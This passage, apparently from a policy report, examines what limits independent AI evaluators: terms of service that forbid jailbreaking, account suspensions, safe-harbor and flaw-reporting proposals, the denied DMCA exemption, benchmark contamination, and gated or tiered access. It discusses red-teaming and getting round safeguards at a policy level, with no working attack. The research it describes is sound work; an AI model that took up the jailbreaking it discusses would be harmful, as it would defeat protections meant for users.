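The evidence of how widely interpretability libraries are used is mostly indirect. TransformerLens had 954 stars and 216 forks on GitHub in May 2024, and Neuronpedia had 794 stars and 98 forks in April 2026. A star takes one click and a fork may never lead to any work, so neither number measures how many laboratories depend on the code. Links between projects are better evidence. For example, dictionary_learning uses nnsight to read activations, so everyone who runs that part of its code also uses nnsight.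 Lin's invitation to start-ups is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that they are allowed to build on Neuronpedia.

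## What limits evaluators besides the license on a tool

An evaluator who installs Inspect or garak may use it for anything, but still needs a model to test. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company's terms of service govern what the evaluator may ask it. The evaluator also needs test questions that the model hasn't seen, and the people who hold the best ones often keep them private.

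### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the leading AI companies' terms forbid much of the testing that safety research depends on. The terms ban jailbreaks, getting around safeguards and generating hateful or abusive material, with no clear exception for research. To measure how easily users can get a chatbot to write hate speech, for example, a researcher has to prompt it to write hate speech.

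The researchers knew of accounts suspended during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, except in the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors. Southen had tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees.

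The evidence that the terms deter research is weaker, because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who delayed projects, chose milder attacks than they wanted, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that this sample leaves out anyone who gave up before starting. It therefore can't show how many projects the terms prevented.

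The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) examined some of the same evidence and found it less persuasive, noting that Southen had opened two more accounts and finished his project. It also cited a study in which researchers tried jailbreaks on chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and did not report any trouble. The same researchers did have difficulty with Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, which suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. Partly for that reason, they left Ernie out of their main experiment and ran a smaller one instead. Suspensions do happen and can shrink a study, but nobody has measured how often.

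Researchers responded partly by choosing different models. Longpre and colleagues found that most independent testing focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which was popular because people could run it on their own computers without risking an account. Llama 2's license also prohibited a long list of uses, but researchers apparently worried less about a license Meta would have had to enforce in court than about terms a company could enforce by closing an account.

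### The proposed safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who followed its vulnerability disclosure policy, a set of rules for testing a system and reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also try not to penalize their accounts and would reinstate any it had suspended over good-faith research. In return, researchers would respect other people's privacy, report flaws promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

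Several companies already had safe harbors for conventional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. But Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Researchers whose results embarrass the company can't rely much on that promise, so Longpre and colleagues wanted to take the decision away from the companies.

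A company also has to tell researchers from attackers, since both send it harmful prompts. One proposal would let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta already had a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for research on social media data. But a company could still choose only friendly institutions. The alternative is an open appeals process after a suspension, which requires less screening but interrupts the research.

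Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal law. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, even when done to test a safeguard, and a company can't waive criminal liability.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a follow-up paper with 34 authors. The follow-up paper repeats the request for a safe harbor and proposes a system for reporting what researchers find. A researcher would fill in a standard report that identifies the model, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. For a harmful answer, the report should also include how often the answer appears.

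The follow-up paper also proposes a central office to send each report to everyone affected. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and many products contain a model that the public doesn't know about, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. For sensitive flaws, the office would set a delay before the details became public.

OpenAI made the clearest policy change. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" and research on model vulnerabilities, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. In 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

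In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which connects companies with outside security testers, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking charges over good-faith security research. Standard wording should make it easier for companies to offer protection, but researchers benefit only when they test the models of companies that adopt it.

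### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the DMCA bans bypassing technical locks, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let people study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, supported him and asked the Office to extend the exemption to research on other harmful outputs.

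The Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) reported that the Library of Congress accepted the recommendation. The U.S. Copyright Office called the research socially important and thought it was probably not copyright infringement. But it concluded that section 1201 wasn't what stood in the researchers' way. It considered three supposed locks:

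- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with a valid password, so they haven't broken the login system.
- **Rate limits.** A researcher who spaces out requests to stay under a limit is complying with it.
- **Safeguards.** The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, and countless prompts get through the filters anyway.

The Copyright Office denied a proposed exemption for AI security research after deciding that the obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. Its general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the decision wasn't a statement about the policy behind the research.

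Some supporters were fairly pleased with this reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that these techniques don't violate section 1201. Researchers can now cite an official opinion if a company threatens them under that section. The opinion is less secure than an exemption because a court could disagree with it, and the Office described parts of the evidence as thin. Conventional security researchers have an exemption, and nobody opposed its renewal (Federal Register, 2024).

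The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets December 7, 2026, as the deadline for first comments on ten classes of proposed exemptions. Even if researchers won an exemption, a company could still close their accounts.

### When a model has seen the test

A test score is unreliable if the model has trained on the questions, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 600 of a test's 1,000 questions without having seen them before. If 200 questions chosen at random leaked into its training data with their answers, about 80 of them will be questions it couldn't otherwise solve. If it memorized those answers, it will score about 68% instead of 60% and appear better than a model that scored 65% without contamination.

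A test can end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating. Developers collect training text from the web automatically, so they may pick up a test that someone has posted there, or a forum discussion of its answers. An evaluator can also leak the questions by sending them to a company's hosted model, if the company keeps the prompts and later trains on them.

A license that bans training on a test wouldn't stop a crawler that doesn't check for licenses. It is also hard to enforce, because the test's owner would first have to show that the questions were in a training set that the developer keeps secret. People who build tests have therefore tried other protections, some of which include a license.

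| Protection | Works by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file with a no-derivatives license | Secrecy from crawlers, backed by law | Anyone can decrypt the file and repost it |
| Questions built from copyleft code | Law | Developers may train on copyleft code anyway |
| Delayed publication of new questions | Time, and secrecy until then | Someone has to keep writing questions |
| Private holdout set | Secrecy | Outsiders have to trust whoever holds it |

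Jacovi and colleagues proposed the first method in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023). The owner encrypts the test file and publishes the key beside it. A person can open the file in seconds, but a crawler collects only meaningless characters. The license forbids distributing derivatives, to keep anyone from reposting the questions in readable form.

Encryption provides most of the protection against contamination. The reasoning behind it is sound, but the paper didn't measure how much contamination it prevents. The legal protection is weaker than it looks because Creative Commons' no-derivatives license lets people share a work in other formats, so someone could argue that a decrypted copy is still the same work. An owner who wants to forbid readable copies should say so explicitly.

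Jacovi and colleagues also advised owners not to test a hosted model unless the company promises not to train on the questions. Encrypting the questions doesn't protect them from the company, because the model has to receive readable text.

SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI published in 2025, tests coding agents on fixing bugs and adding features in real software projects. Its 731 public tasks come from projects under copyleft licenses such as the GPL, on the theory that AI companies avoid training on such code for legal reasons. Some developers do filter code by license, as BigCode did when it limited its first large training dataset to permissively licensed code. But a company that considers training fair use has little reason to exclude GPL code, and the code, including the fixes, is publicly available.

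Besides relying on copyleft, Scale AI kept another 858 tasks private and took 276 more from the private code of start-ups. In the first results, leading models solved a smaller share of the start-up tasks than of the public ones. This could be because the public tasks were contaminated or because the start-ups' code is harder to work with.

LiveBench, introduced by White and colleagues in 2024, regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as new mathematics competitions and news articles. A model can't have memorized a competition that took place after its training ended, so there is strong reason to think this method works, even without an experiment. The protection weakens once the questions are public and developers train new models. LiveBench also delays publishing its newest questions, whereas code awaiting its BUSL change date can already be read.

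Private holdout sets have the best experimental support. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test of school mathematics, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops, which suggests they had memorized part of it. The most advanced models showed little or no drop, so contamination doesn't inflate every score.

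Outsiders have to trust the holder of a private set of test questions, because they can't check the questions for errors and the holder may have shared them. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI, which had funded its mathematics test FrontierMath, had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Because of this access, Epoch AI withheld a separate set of problems from OpenAI.

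### Gated downloads and vetted access

Some test material, such as detailed questions about making weapons, is dangerous because of what it could teach people, so its owner wants to keep it away from attackers as well as crawlers. The mildest control is a gated download, which requires people to log in, give their contact details and accept terms. On Hugging Face, the owner can approve requests automatically or review each one. Automatic approval gives the owner a record of who accepted the terms, which could help with a contract claim, but it won't stop someone who gives a false name.

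With vetted access, a person at the laboratory, university or government body that holds the material decides who can use it. Reasonable criteria include who the applicant is, what they want to test, whether they need the full material, and how they will store it. None of these requires a judgment about copyright, and the holder can refuse access without going to court.

Vetting can also be unfair. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's employees made it easier to get into its research programs, and said applicants sometimes never heard back. An organization that holds dangerous test material could avoid some of this unfairness by publishing its vetting criteria, answering every request and having an independent party hear appeals.

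Once an approved researcher has a copy, the holder depends on that person's honesty and security. The first LLaMA leaked within about a week of going to approved researchers. It is safer to let researchers work with the material on the holder's computers. In 2024, the Copyright Office recommended a version of this for collections of films and books. Researchers from other nonprofit universities could analyze a collection on the host university's servers over a secure connection, but couldn't download it. For a dangerous test set, the holder could run the test itself and give the evaluator only the scores.

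### Tiered release of model weights

Evaluators can also be limited by their access to the models themselves. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. More dangerous models would stay restricted. They consider access to the weights a more pressing issue than license terms, which they say are often hard to enforce, and cite the reported Chinese military use of Llama.

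Developers currently set their own risk thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks, although those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes that government AI safety institutes develop common risk thresholds and document how to test for them. It considers formal international standards too slow for now, but concedes that the institutes have different priorities.

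A tier controls access only until another developer publishes a comparable model. In December 2026, Raschka estimated the lag at three months, so this control might not last long, though an average lag doesn't show when a particular dangerous ability will become available.

Tiered release also limits evaluators. A researcher can send prompts to a hosted model but can't train a sparse autoencoder on it without access to its activations. If developers withhold the weights of their riskiest models, outsiders can't inspect the models that most need it. A middle tier of access for vetted researchers would help, preferably on computers that the developer or a trusted institution controls.

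### One evaluator and three missing pieces

Suppose a two-person nonprofit wants to find out how often a company's chatbot helps with fraud when users write in Zulu. It has an MIT-licensed evaluation harness, which it may use for any purpose. In each row of the table, the nonprofit lacks only one thing it needs.

| What is missing | What the nonprofit can still do | Who can remove the barrier |
|---|---|---|
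| Access to the model | Test a similar open-weight model | The company |
| Permission to test | Ask for an exemption, or risk a suspension | The company |
| The test questions | Write its own, or ask the holder to run the test | The holder of the questions |

Without access to the chatbot, evaluators can't run the harness on it. Results from another model may offer a clue, since similar models often share flaws, but they can't show how often this chatbot helps with fraud.

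Lack of permission is a less absolute barrier, because the nonprofit can still open an account and start testing. Suppose it has 500 prompts and the chatbot gives harmful help on 3% of them. The full test would find about 15 harmful answers. If the company suspends the account after 60 prompts, the nonprofit would find about two on average, and there is a 16% chance it would find none. It might then wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe. Even if it finds one or two, it can't reliably estimate how often the problem occurs, which Longpre and Appel want flaw reports to include.

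Missing questions are the easiest of the three to replace. The nonprofit can write new prompts with Zulu speakers, although this takes time and the results won't be directly comparable with published scores. It might lack the expertise to write good questions about weapons, and publishing them could be dangerous. It would then depend on whether the holder of the existing questions agrees to share them.

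Changing the license on the harness wouldn't remove any of these barriers. A stricter license could add one, but probably not for this nonprofit. If the harness were under BUSL with no additional use grant, a commercial auditor running the same test for a client would have to pay for a license or switch to one of the permissively licensed alternatives. The auditor might need a few days to switch tools, but couldn't substitute another model for the one the client wants tested.
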